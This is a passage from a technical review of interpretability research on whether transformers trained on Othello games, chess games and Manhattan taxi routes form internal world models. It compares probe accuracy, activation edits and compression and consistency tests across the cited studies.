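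The larger training set barely changed the transformer's inductive bias scores, which rose from 0.668 and 0.593 to 0.703 and 0.624. Its accuracy on the majority task improved much more, from 88.9% to 95.6%. Weak play therefore can't explain the low scores. Still, these are different networks from Othello-GPT, and the transformer has 12 layers instead of 8. None of the studies cited here ran the inductive bias probe on the released random-game or championship model.

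### Which readable state does the model use?

The 2025 team prefers to test learning partly because they have doubts about what ordinary probes establish. Their grouping hypothesis illustrates one of these doubts. The board determines the legal moves, so any activations that contain the board also contain the legal moves. A sufficiently flexible probe could read both, and its success would not show which one the model relies on. Correcting the probe's score for easy cues doesn't solve this because, as Garg notes, the corrected score still doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

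Interventions provide a partial answer. When researchers edit one square in the random-game model's activations, its predictions change to the legal moves of the edited board. Chawla and colleagues obtained similar results in models trained on other rules. A stored list of currently legal moves could not produce this change, because it doesn't contain the information needed to work out which moves become legal when a square changes colour. The random-game model therefore uses the contents of individual squares to predict the next move.

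However, these experiments measure only an edit's effect on the next move. Editing a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal next should leave the predictions unchanged, whether or not the model uses its record of that disc. The existing scores therefore provide little evidence about the squares that matter most to the grouping hypothesis. An experimenter could edit such a disc and continue the game until it affects which moves are legal, but by then the transformer might have recomputed the disc's original colour from the move list. The edit would have to cover the later positions too, and even a successful result would concern the task the model was trained on, not how it generalises to a new one.

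## Chess models whose board probe stays right when the move is illegal

The random-game Othello model uses the board that a probe can read, but a study of chess models reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and tested them against programs that try to make them play illegal moves. All the models played some, but misleading a model's board probe was a poor way to cause them. According to the abstract, the boards that the probes read have "no causal role" in most of the models, though the body of the paper more cautiously describes a limited causal connection.

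### Soundness and the search for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the model's choice, which in the main experiments is its most probable move. The condition is

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset$$

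Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the whole set of legal continuations, and it needs no acceptance threshold. It also differs from consistency, because a sound model may choose different legal moves after two move orders that reach the same position, and an unsound model may choose the same illegal move after both.

They settled for soundness partly because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can learn every regular language exactly from valid examples alone. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can still come to generate only valid sequences.

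To look for violations, Balogh and Jelasity let each model play Black against a program that plays only legal moves. The program picks the move with the highest value of some function $f$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} f(sa)$$

For the strongest opponent, the Illegal Move Oracle, $f$ is the highest probability that the model assigns to any illegal reply. If White has three legal moves, and the most probable illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 10% and 35%, the oracle plays the third move. It looks only one reply ahead but repeats the search every turn.

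The Board State Oracle instead plays the move that maximises the error of a linear board probe. Three simpler opponents serve as comparisons. One plays random legal moves, another plays the legal move the model ranks lowest (as in the adversarial detours), and the third plays the legal move it ranks highest.

The 24 models cover every combination of six training sets and four objectives. Three sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between the chess engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Every model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and reads a move such as e2e4 as two tokens, the starting square and the destination.

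The standard objective is to predict the next token in the game record. An alternative is to predict a uniform distribution over all legal next tokens, which teaches even a model trained on expert games about legal moves that experts avoid. Balogh and Jelasity trained models on each objective with and without a joint probe, a linear readout of the board from the last layer that is trained together with the model. For models without a joint probe, they trained a probe on the last layer afterwards.

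### Rare errors that are easy to provoke

On ordinary games outside the training data, the 12 models trained on the largest random, engine and human sets played legally between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Strictly, a single illegal move makes a model unsound, so all 12 are unsound, as is the random-game Othello model. The contests with adversarial opponents measure how easily the errors can be found.

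Against the model trained on 10 million random games with the standard objective, the Illegal Move Oracle succeeded in 97% of 1,000 games. Each game began with a different ten-move opening from the training set, because two deterministic players would otherwise repeat a single game. The games lasted about 52 further moves on average, half of them by the model. At its ordinary rate of 99.86% legal moves, the chance of an error in 26 moves would be

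$$1 - 0.9986^{26} \approx 0.04$$

so the opponent raised the failure rate from about one game in 25 to nearly every game.

The model failed in 50% of the games by predicting that the game had ended when it had not, and in 45% by trying to make an illegal move. The false endings are also mistakes about the rules, since no random game in the training set ended by resignation or agreement. In unseen games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, the model predicted the end after the final move, and nowhere earlier, only 68% of the time.

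On the largest random set, random moves beat the model trained with the even-distribution objective in 87% of games, but those games lasted 131 moves on average after the opening. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models collapse soon after that point. Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models lack a board representation independent of the game's length. But a transformer also receives information about each token's position, and it has never learned to handle token positions past the longest training game. These could disrupt the computation even in a model that tracked the board well up to then.

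### Human games and unfamiliar openings

With the standard objective, the model trained on Lichess games looks much safer than the one trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because it keeps to familiar positions, so they repeated the test from random legal openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, counting both players' moves. The table gives the approximate percentage of games in which each opponent succeeded.

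| Opponent's choice of move | Random-game model, familiar opening | Lichess model, familiar opening | Lichess, 20 random moves | Lichess, 40 random moves | Lichess, 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invites the likeliest illegal reply | 97 | 39 | 67 | 79 | 86 |
| Maximises the probe's error | 54 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Ranked lowest by the model | 52 | 7 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Random | 67 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
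| Ranked highest by the model | 17 | 29 | 20 | 24 | 35 |

The increase fits their explanation. A model of human play puts most of its probability on a few good moves, which tend to lead to more positions of the kind it has seen. The championship Othello model's trouble with detours may have a similar cause. However, the familiar openings were only ten moves long, so part of the increase may come from starting later in the game. Testing familiar openings of 40 or 60 moves would show how much.

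The 29% in the bottom row is less damaging than it looks because most of those failures were false endings. In the Lichess data, 70% of games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. A model that predicts the end of such a game may be making a good guess that a player will resign, rather than a mistake about chess. The difference between legal and likely continuations also complicated the Othello compression test.

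### The board that the probe reads

The Board State Oracle reduces the probe's accuracy, yet it did worse than random play against both models in the table. If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, an opponent that causes errors in that board should do well.

Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the illegal moves that this opponent provoked were legal on the probe's board. If a misread board had caused these errors, many of the moves should have been. In the 12 models trained on the largest sets, only 2% to 19% were legal on that board. In the models trained on 500,000 games, the share was 26% to 58%, so a wrong board may explain many of their mistakes. The figures lack a baseline. An illegal move picked at random would rarely become legal because a probe misread two or three squares, so even 14%, the figure for the largest random set with the standard objective,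 could be well above chance.

On the three largest datasets, the joint probes read nearly every square correctly in ordinary games, but the Illegal Move Oracle still beat the random-game model in 98% of games with a joint probe and 97% without one. However, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) reports that supplying the board during training improved performance on small datasets.

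After unfamiliar openings of 60 random moves, joint training cut the Lichess model's failure rate from 50% to 34% against a random opponent and from 86% to 80% against the strongest opponent. With 1,000 games per figure, sampling error can't explain the drop against the random opponent, although that drop could still reflect a difference between two training runs. So the general finding that a joint probe has a negligible effect on soundness doesn't hold for this model's hardest test.

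Balogh and Jelasity also compared gradients at the last layer. They computed the direction in which changing the activation vector would most increase the probe's error, and the direction that would most increase the move predictor's error. The average cosine between the two was at most 0.034 in every model, which corresponds to an angle of at least 88 degrees. They conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

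### Why the last layer may be too late

All of these probes read the last layer, where the model may already have finished using the board. The gradient result is the easiest to examine. Both the probe and the move predictor apply a linear map to $x$ and then a softmax. For a readout with weights $V$, predicted probabilities $p$ and correct answer $y$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = V^\top(p - y)$$

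This is a weighted sum of the readout's weight vectors. The angle between the two gradients therefore shows whether the probe and the move predictor read the same directions at the last layer, but not how earlier layers computed the values along them.

A network with three activations is enough to show the difference. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be 1 or 0 depending on whether two facts about the board are true, and suppose that a certain move is legal only if both are. The last layer multiplies them and stores the result in the third place:

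$$(b_1, b_2, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (b_1, b_2, b_1b_2)$$

A probe decodes the board from the first two numbers, and the move predictor uses only the third, so their gradients are orthogonal. Changing $b_1$ after the last layer therefore has no effect on the move, but changing it one layer earlier can make a legal move illegal, because the network computes the move entirely from the board.

Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions also tend to be nearly perpendicular. Chawla and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.03 between unrelated probe directions in 512 dimensions, and the chess models have 768.

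The Board State Oracle's weakness has a similar explanation. A model has less need to preserve the board after using it, so a probe error at the last layer may mean that the model has discarded part of the board, not that it ever had the wrong one. The Oracle may therefore be steering towards positions that are hard for the probe but not for the model. It also counts errors on all 64 squares, many of which don't affect whether the model's preferred move is legal.

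The choice of labels may add to the probe's errors. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, but according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), earlier chess probes worked only with mine/theirs labels. For the three largest sets, the probes trained after the model was trained got 94% to 97% of all squares right, or two to four squares wrong per board. Counting only squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one, they got 84% to 93% right. The labels can't explain all the errors, since the joint probes used the same labels and were almost perfect.

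### Edits in the middle layers of chess models

Two years earlier, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had probed and edited chess models layer by layer. Karvonen suspected that the Othello model trained on human games had done poorly because it had seen too few games, and so trained 8-layer and 16-layer chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess, which the models read one character at a time. Balogh and Jelasity later used the same collection of games.

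With mine/theirs labels, a linear probe got 99.1% of squares right in the 8-layer model, where accuracy peaked at layer 6, and 99.6% in the 16-layer model. Probes of untrained networks got about 75%. A model of human play can therefore have an accurate linear board if it learns from enough games. This makes the small training set a more likely cause of the championship model's poor board. A reader's comment on the work, *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, points out that probes are less reliable for whole positions than for single squares.

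Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the model uses the board, its new moves should be legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, 41.0% of the 8-layer model's moves were legal on that board, since it often moved the missing piece. Editing middle and later layers raised the figure to 90.4%. In the 16-layer model, it rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

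The edit seems to do more than stop the model from choosing that piece. In the published results, 90.4% of the 8-layer model's moves after the edit were legal on the altered board, but only 81.8% were legal on the real one. At least 8.6% of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone, such as moves onto the vacated square. Before the edit, at most 0.2% were. In one example, the edit also made the probe's reading of other pawns less clear.

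Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, with these results:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the altered board (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Editing layer 5 alone worked almost as well as editing several layers. Editing layer 8 gave 42.5%, close to the 41.0% without an edit. An experimenter who edited only this last layer would have concluded that the board representation had no effect on the moves.

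Chawla and colleagues found a similar limit in a model trained on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled tokens. They gave the model an ordinary game and rotated its activations at one layer to match the scrambled version. At every layer except the last, the model then predicted the correct scrambled moves almost perfectly.

These results show that a negative finding at the last layer is weak evidence, but they don't establish that Balogh and Jelasity's models use a board in their middle layers. Those models are different networks, and nobody has reported the corresponding edits to them.

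### An experiment that could decide

When a model makes an illegal move even though the probe recovers the correct board, the model may not be using its board representation, or it may be using it but applying the rules badly. The correct board may also appear only after the model has begun to select a move. The types of error make bad rule application plausible. The Illegal Move Oracle often induces attempts to move a piece that is blocked or that must stay in place to protect the king, and models trained on random games have particular trouble with king moves. A model could represent the position of every piece correctly and still fail to detect an attack on the square its king is moving to.

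An experiment could separate these cases because Balogh and Jelasity released their trained networks and probes in *chess-models*. One would train mine/theirs probes at all 12 layers, then edit single squares that make particular moves legal or illegal, both at each layer alone and at several together. The predicted moves should change accordingly. As controls, one would add random vectors of the same length and edit squares that don't affect the next move.

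*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a related test on a 28-layer language model, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Replacing one board's layer 25 activations with the other's produced the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the swap and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The layer that matters evidently varies between models, so a test has to cover every layer. Swapping whole activation vectors is also too coarse for the question about chess, because by layer 25 the vectors may already encode the chosen move as well as the board. Editing only the probe's directions for one square would avoid this problem.

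The most informative positions would be those just before an illegal move. If a middle layer represents a square incorrectly, and correcting it makes the model's move legal, then the model was using a wrong board. If the middle-layer board is right, and edits to it still change the predicted moves as expected, the error comes from how the model applies the rules. The claim that the board representation has no causal role would gain real support if the board were readable throughout the network but edits to it had no more effect than the controls at any layer or combination of layers.

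## A street-navigation model with an accurate map that fails the compression test

A transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan failed the compression test about half the time, although a linear probe could read its location with 99% accuracy. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, traced the model's errors through its activations and found that it has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its location on long routes unlike those in its training data. This explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it.

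### Taxi routes as sequences

Vafa and colleagues built the routes from the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with at most one street leaving an intersection in each of eight compass directions. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the direction of each move and a token that ends the ride. It doesn't name the intersections in between, so the model must infer the taxi's location from the moves. Because a ride may end only at its destination, the state consists of the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states.

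They used three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. The table shows results for the best model for each kind of route.

| Training routes | Sequences (millions) | Parameters | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 | 89 million | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
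| Noisy shortest paths | 31 | 1.5 billion | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 | 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models almost always propose a legal move, and the shortest-path model finds the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The random-walk model is the most puzzling, because it distinguishes different states almost perfectly but treats two routes to the same state alike only half the time. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked continuations of only one move, so the disagreement appears only in longer continuations.

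### An impossible map

To visualise what the random-walk model had learned, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its output. They sampled its routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and followed each route on the true map. Where a route used a street that doesn't exist, an algorithm added the false street that let the route continue longest. The resulting map has streets that leave an intersection heading north-west but lead east, and others that would need flyovers.

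As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed a direction in a fifth of them, which matched the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes. They concluded that the model does not simply have the right map and make occasional transcription errors.

The control rules out isolated errors, after which the route continues from the right place, but not an accurate map combined with a mistaken location. A model that tracks its location incorrectly may produce moves that fit the streets around some other intersection, and the algorithm then has to add nonexistent streets to accommodate them.

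Detours also caused trouble for the random-walk model, but only when they were very frequent. When the experimenters replaced half of its moves with detours, at least 93% of its routes were still valid. When they replaced three quarters, 74% were valid with random detours and 51% with adversarial ones. The two shortest-path models did far worse, with at most 8% of their routes valid when detours replaced only 10% of moves.

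### Reading and changing the model's location

Beckmann and colleagues located the taxi with a method even simpler than a trained probe. They computed one vector per intersection by averaging the model's activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. To decode a new position, they found the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

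They then tested whether the model uses these vectors. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, both one move from the same destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached $X$, they edited the activations at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the vectors for the two intersections. If the model uses its encoded position, it should choose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination after the edit. It did so in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edit used the vectors of random intersections and 0% without an edit. In a larger test, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

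The evidence for the streets is good but less complete. For each compass direction, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the vector of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% with shuffled labels. To test the model's own computation, they inserted one intersection's vector, gave the model a move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct intersection's vector grew most for 76.6% of streets.

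The model works out its location from the positions it has already computed for recent moves, not from the full list of moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased these positions from the activations of earlier moves, the accuracy of the decoded location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. The model can therefore use earlier positions to recover from a brief error, but it depends on most of them being right.

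To choose a direction, the model uses another mechanism, an encoding of the destination's bearing that Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it from the activations, the model reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. The model's ability to make legal moves is therefore partly separate from its ability to head for a destination.

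### Thousands of intersections in a small space

Each activation vector has 1,600 numbers, too few to give every intersection a direction perpendicular to all the others. Just 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection vectors that Beckmann and colleagues extracted. The directions therefore overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. This works when few features are active at once, as is the case here because a taxi is only ever at one intersection.

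The cost is interference. Let $u_T$ and $u_V$ now be unit vectors for the true intersection $T$ and a wrong one $V$. After subtracting the overall average, we can write the activations as

$$h = w\,u_T + n$$

where $w$ is the strength of the position signal and $n$ is everything else, perpendicular to $u_T$. The true intersection then scores $w$, and the wrong one scores $w\cos\theta + n \cdot u_V$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The wrong intersection wins if

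$$n \cdot u_V > w(1 - \cos\theta)$$

The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour's is 48°, a cosine of about 0.67. With a typical signal of 420, interference must exceed 139 units for the neighbour to score higher than the correct intersection. With a signal of 171, the median in the most severe failures, the threshold is only 56. The usual interference along an intersection's direction is about 51, so a neighbour can easily score higher when the signal is weak.

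Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that this is enough to cause errors. When they weakened the position signal and added random noise in rides where the model had the right location, it began to make illegal moves. In rides where the model was about to make an illegal move, removing the interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

The signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route so far is unlikely and when many other intersections have similar vectors. Interference grows as the ride gets longer. The random pairs of intersections used to reconstruct the map were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. Rides between them often reached positions that were rare in training, at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides.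 They made up 5.4% of those in the test and accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

Frequent detours have a similar effect. A single forced move disrupts the position signal no more than one of the model's own moves. But adversarial detours usually lead away from the destination, so the ride becomes long and improbable.

### Similar vectors for intersections with the same legal moves

The way the model arranges its intersection vectors limits how often a mistaken location leads to an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with a different set of legal moves, and averaged the vectors in each group. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closest to the average of its own group. The intersection that the model is most likely to confuse with the correct one therefore often has the same legal moves. If both allow only north and east, for example,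 the model will still choose a legal move.

When a wrong intersection was briefly strongest without causing an illegal move, it typically had exactly the same legal moves as the true one, whereas one that caused an illegal move typically shared only about a third of them. Across 1,500 rides between distant intersections, a wrong intersection was strongest at 1.52% of steps, and the true one became strongest again within five moves about two thirds of the time.

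This grouping resembles the one that the 2025 team proposed for Othello boards with the same legal moves, but here the model can still tell intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller random-walk model during training. After 3,000 of 300,000 steps, its vectors gave the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be identified with 90% accuracy. By the end of training, 99.6% could be, and most of the grouping remained. The model seems to learn what kind of intersection it is at before it learns the specific intersection.

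### Both routes begin from the right place

If the random-walk model failed the compression test because it didn't represent two routes as meeting, the locations decoded from its activations at the end of those routes should differ. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, 52 that passed the test and 94 that failed. In every pair, the activations for both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection.

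The passing and failing pairs differed mainly in their distance from the destination. Of the 63 pairs with a destination at most 40 moves away, 41 passed, compared with 11 of the 83 pairs with a more distant destination.

To isolate the effect of distance, Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, each pair meeting at an intersection, and changed only the destination token.

| Moves to destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
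|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Both routes decoded to the right intersection in 419 of the 420 combinations of route pair and destination, but the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the destination moved farther away. The model can treat two routes alike, since all 60 pairs passed with destinations 5 to 11 moves away, even though the test checked roughly 1,300 moves per pair. Longer continuations give the test more chances to find a disagreement, but they explain only part of the drop. Between the fifth and the last row, the median continuation length barely changes, while the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167.

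These results also explain how a model can have a probe accuracy of 99% and still score poorly on the compression test. Probe accuracy is averaged over all steps, while a single disagreement is enough for a pair to fail the compression test. If the wrong intersection is strongest at 1.52% of steps, thirty continuations of 85 moves contain about 39 such steps.

An illegal move alone does not make a pair fail, however, because the model can make the same mistake after both routes. Very early in its training, the smaller model scored 0.404 on compression, although only 1.8% of its rides between distant intersections stayed on real streets. The model's predictions may differ after two routes to the same place because its position signal depends partly on the route. When the signal is weak, a small difference could decide whether a wrong intersection determines the predictions.

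### Reinforcing the correct position

If lost position causes the failures, telling the model where it is should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's vector at layer 11 after every move and repeated the three tests:

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between distant intersections with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides with adversarial detours that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
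| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit reduced the number of rides with illegal moves by about two thirds but closed only about a third of the gap between the compression score and 1. Some of the remaining failures may come from interference, which the edit doesn't remove. Adding the same vector after both routes also makes their activations more alike, which might raise the compression score even if the vector carried no useful information. Adding an irrelevant vector to both would test this. Greater similarity would not explain the drop in illegal moves, though, which supports the idea that the correct position helps.

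Beckmann and colleagues also cite a correlation of −0.957 between the compression score and the rate of illegal moves in the table of distances. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because it comes from only seven averages and anything that worsens with distance would correlate strongly with the score. Counting the failing pairs in which the disputed move was illegal would give more direct evidence. In the other pairs, small differences around the 1% threshold could have caused the failure.

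### Models trained on shortest paths

For the two models trained on shortest paths, the evidence from activations and from behaviour mostly agrees that neither has a good map. The averaging method identified only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Position edits worked in more than half of the cases for only 14.9% and 16.9% of intersections, and the street probes found the correct next intersection for 23.5% and 12.2% of legal moves. Both models fail the compression test almost completely. They have a working goal compass, which may help them find routes without a good map.

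Decoding accuracy depends on the decoder, however. On the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe located the taxi correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. The first figure is close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported. But edits using the probe's directions redirected the model in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits using the averages and 2.5% without an edit. Judged by the probe score alone, the model's map would have looked much better than it is.

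The noisy shortest-path model's map is far worse than the large random-walk model's, but the total amount of training is unlikely to be the cause. The two models have the same architecture, and the noisy shortest-path model trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, against 4.7 billion in a single pass for the random-walk model. The random walks included about three times as many different routes, so the comparison doesn't fully settle whether a model needs varied data or just more data.

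### Training a model to predict its next state

A transformer can consult the whole list of moves at every step, so nothing forces it to summarise the past in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to change this through training. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network $g$ that receives only the transformer's last-layer vector $h_t$ and the next token $a_{t+1}$, and has to predict the next vector:

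$$\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, a_{t+1})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{vector}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. The second penalises the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the true $h_{t+1}$, and the third penalises differences between the token predictions made from each. On the Manhattan routes, $g$ also predicts up to eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as input. After training, the transformer works without $g$.

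Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and vector predictions are both exact, $h_t$ is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. But $h_t$ can still differ after two routes to the same state, because it may also record the route. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with small prediction errors will pass the compression test.

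The new objective raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 in narrower 48-layer models with 88 million parameters, trained on the random walks. With random detours on three quarters of the moves, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. Another method, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once, did equally well on detours but scored only 0.64 on compression.

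These compression scores are not comparable with the 0.50 of the original random-walk model. Teoh and colleagues tested only pairs of intersections at most 50 moves apart, whereas Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original version of the test on both narrow models, most of their advantage disappeared, as one would expect from the effect of distant destinations:

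| Model trained on random walks | Steps with a wrong intersection strongest | Rides with no illegal move | Adversarial detour success | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.52% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Narrow, usual training | 0.56% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Narrow, next-latent prediction | 0.24% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

Next-latent prediction also improved the map. The street probes found the correct next intersection for 94.8% of legal moves, compared with 81.9% in the narrow model with the usual training.

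The last column is hard to reconcile with the view that the compression score mainly reflects lost position. The best model loses its position about a sixth as often as the original and makes far fewer illegal moves, yet its compression score is only 0.03 higher. Lost position therefore explains the illegal moves much better than it explains the compression score. The rates of wrong intersections come from a different set of rides, and the compression test may be so strict that even rare errors make most pairs fail. But part of the failure may also have another cause, such as legal moves with probabilities close to the 1% threshold.

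### What carries over to the championship Othello model

None of the studies cited here traces the championship model's failures in this way. Recent work on how Othello models compute, including work by Cao and colleagues, still uses the random-game model.

The championship model resembles the shortest-path models more than the random-walk model. Like them, it learned from sequences chosen to reach a goal, scores near zero on compression, and fails in most games when detours replace 10% of its moves. But it is less reliable than they are, even on familiar material. In tests by Li and colleagues, about one in 20 of its top moves in ordinary tournament games was illegal, while the shortest-path model's moves on ordinary routes are almost always legal. Because it makes so many errors in familiar games, long, unfamiliar continuations can't fully explain its failures.

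Superposition may also matter less in Othello. The Manhattan model must distinguish thousands of intersections, while an Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible contents each. Two directions per square, or 128 in total, are enough to represent any board, and Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions. Other features take up some of that space, but the board does not require the superposition found in the Manhattan model.

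The Manhattan experiments still suggest ways to investigate the championship model. The easiest would be to repeat the compression test with continuations of one move, then two, and so on. The random-walk model has a perfect score at one move. If the championship model already fails at one move, an error that develops over longer continuations can't be the cause. Counting disagreements about illegal moves separately would keep expert preferences out of the result.

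With a mine/theirs probe, one could check whether the model represents the same board after f5 f6 e6 as after e6 f6 f5, and follow its board through the continuations to see where the first wrong square appears. One could also test the effect of unfamiliar play by comparing tournament continuations with random ones of the same length, since Othello has no destination to move farther away. A third test would add the vectors for the correct board after every move. If the model then stopped making illegal moves, errors in its board representation would have caused them. If it continued, the single-square edits proposed for the chess models could show whether it was using the board but applying the rules badly.

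## How decodability and consistent behaviour come apart

Researchers have run both a probe and a consistency test on only some of the models described so far.

| Model | Probe result | Consistency result | Both on the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random-game model | 99.6% of squares (linear, mine/theirs) | Compression 0.98 | Yes |
| Othello, championship model | 90.6% of squares (non-linear, black/white) | Compression 0.00 | Yes, but without a linear mine/theirs probe |
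| Othello, 12-layer transformer | None | Same guess for 85% of same-board pairs after fine-tuning | No |
| Chess, 10 million random games, joint probe | Nearly 100% of squares | Strongest opponent forces an error in 98% of games | Yes, but the test is for legality |
| Chess, Karvonen's 8-layer model | 99.1% of squares (linear, mine/theirs) | None | No |
| Manhattan, random walks | 99% of locations | Compression 0.50 | Yes |
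| Manhattan, shortest paths | 91% of locations | Compression 0.10 | Yes |
| Manhattan, noisy shortest paths | 92% of locations | Compression 0.05 | Yes |

The clearest conflict is in the Manhattan random-walk model, where the probe is almost perfect but the compression score is mediocre. No fully trained model in the table has both a high compression score and a probe that fails for every choice of labels.

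### Two artificial models

Simple designs show that decodability and consistent behaviour don't guarantee each other. Suppose that an Othello model stores three numbers for each of the 64 squares, representing "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The number for the square's true content is 1 and the other two are 0. This takes 192 numbers. Another 56 record which of the 56 possible three-move openings the players chose, and 60 record the move number. These 308 numbers fit into Othello-GPT's 512 activations, and a linear probe can read the board from them without error.

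This model, however, takes its moves from a table that lists one complete game for each opening. The openings f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 reach the same board, but the table gives f4 after the first and d6 after the second, so the model fails the compression test on this pair. Editing its stored board would not change its moves.

With a small change, the model plays only legal moves but still plays inconsistently. It works out the legal moves from its board representation, then plays the alphabetically last one if the game began with f5 and the alphabetically first one otherwise. In the position above, it again plays f4 after one move order and d6 after the other. Editing the board representation would now change its moves, as it does in the random-game model. An accurate probe and a successful edit therefore don't guarantee consistency, even together, because a model may use the order of the moves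 as well as the board.

For the opposite case, let $r$ be 1 for a disc of the player to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square. Let $k$ be a key, either 1 or −1, that depends on the order of the moves. The model stores $k$ once and stores $x = rk$ for each square instead of $r$. A linear probe can't reliably tell the player's discs from the opponent's, for the same reason that it can't read black and white from the random-game model. Of the four combinations of $r = \pm 1$ and $k = \pm 1$, it can get at most three right. But a single hidden layer can unscramble the board:

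$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - k) - 1$$

This needs two neurons per square, or 128 of the 2,048 in one of Othello-GPT's MLPs. If the model computes its moves from $r$ alone and gets the rules right, it passes both the compression test and the distinction test, even though its scrambled activations can differ between move orders. A linear probe might still succeed at a later layer, after the unscrambling.

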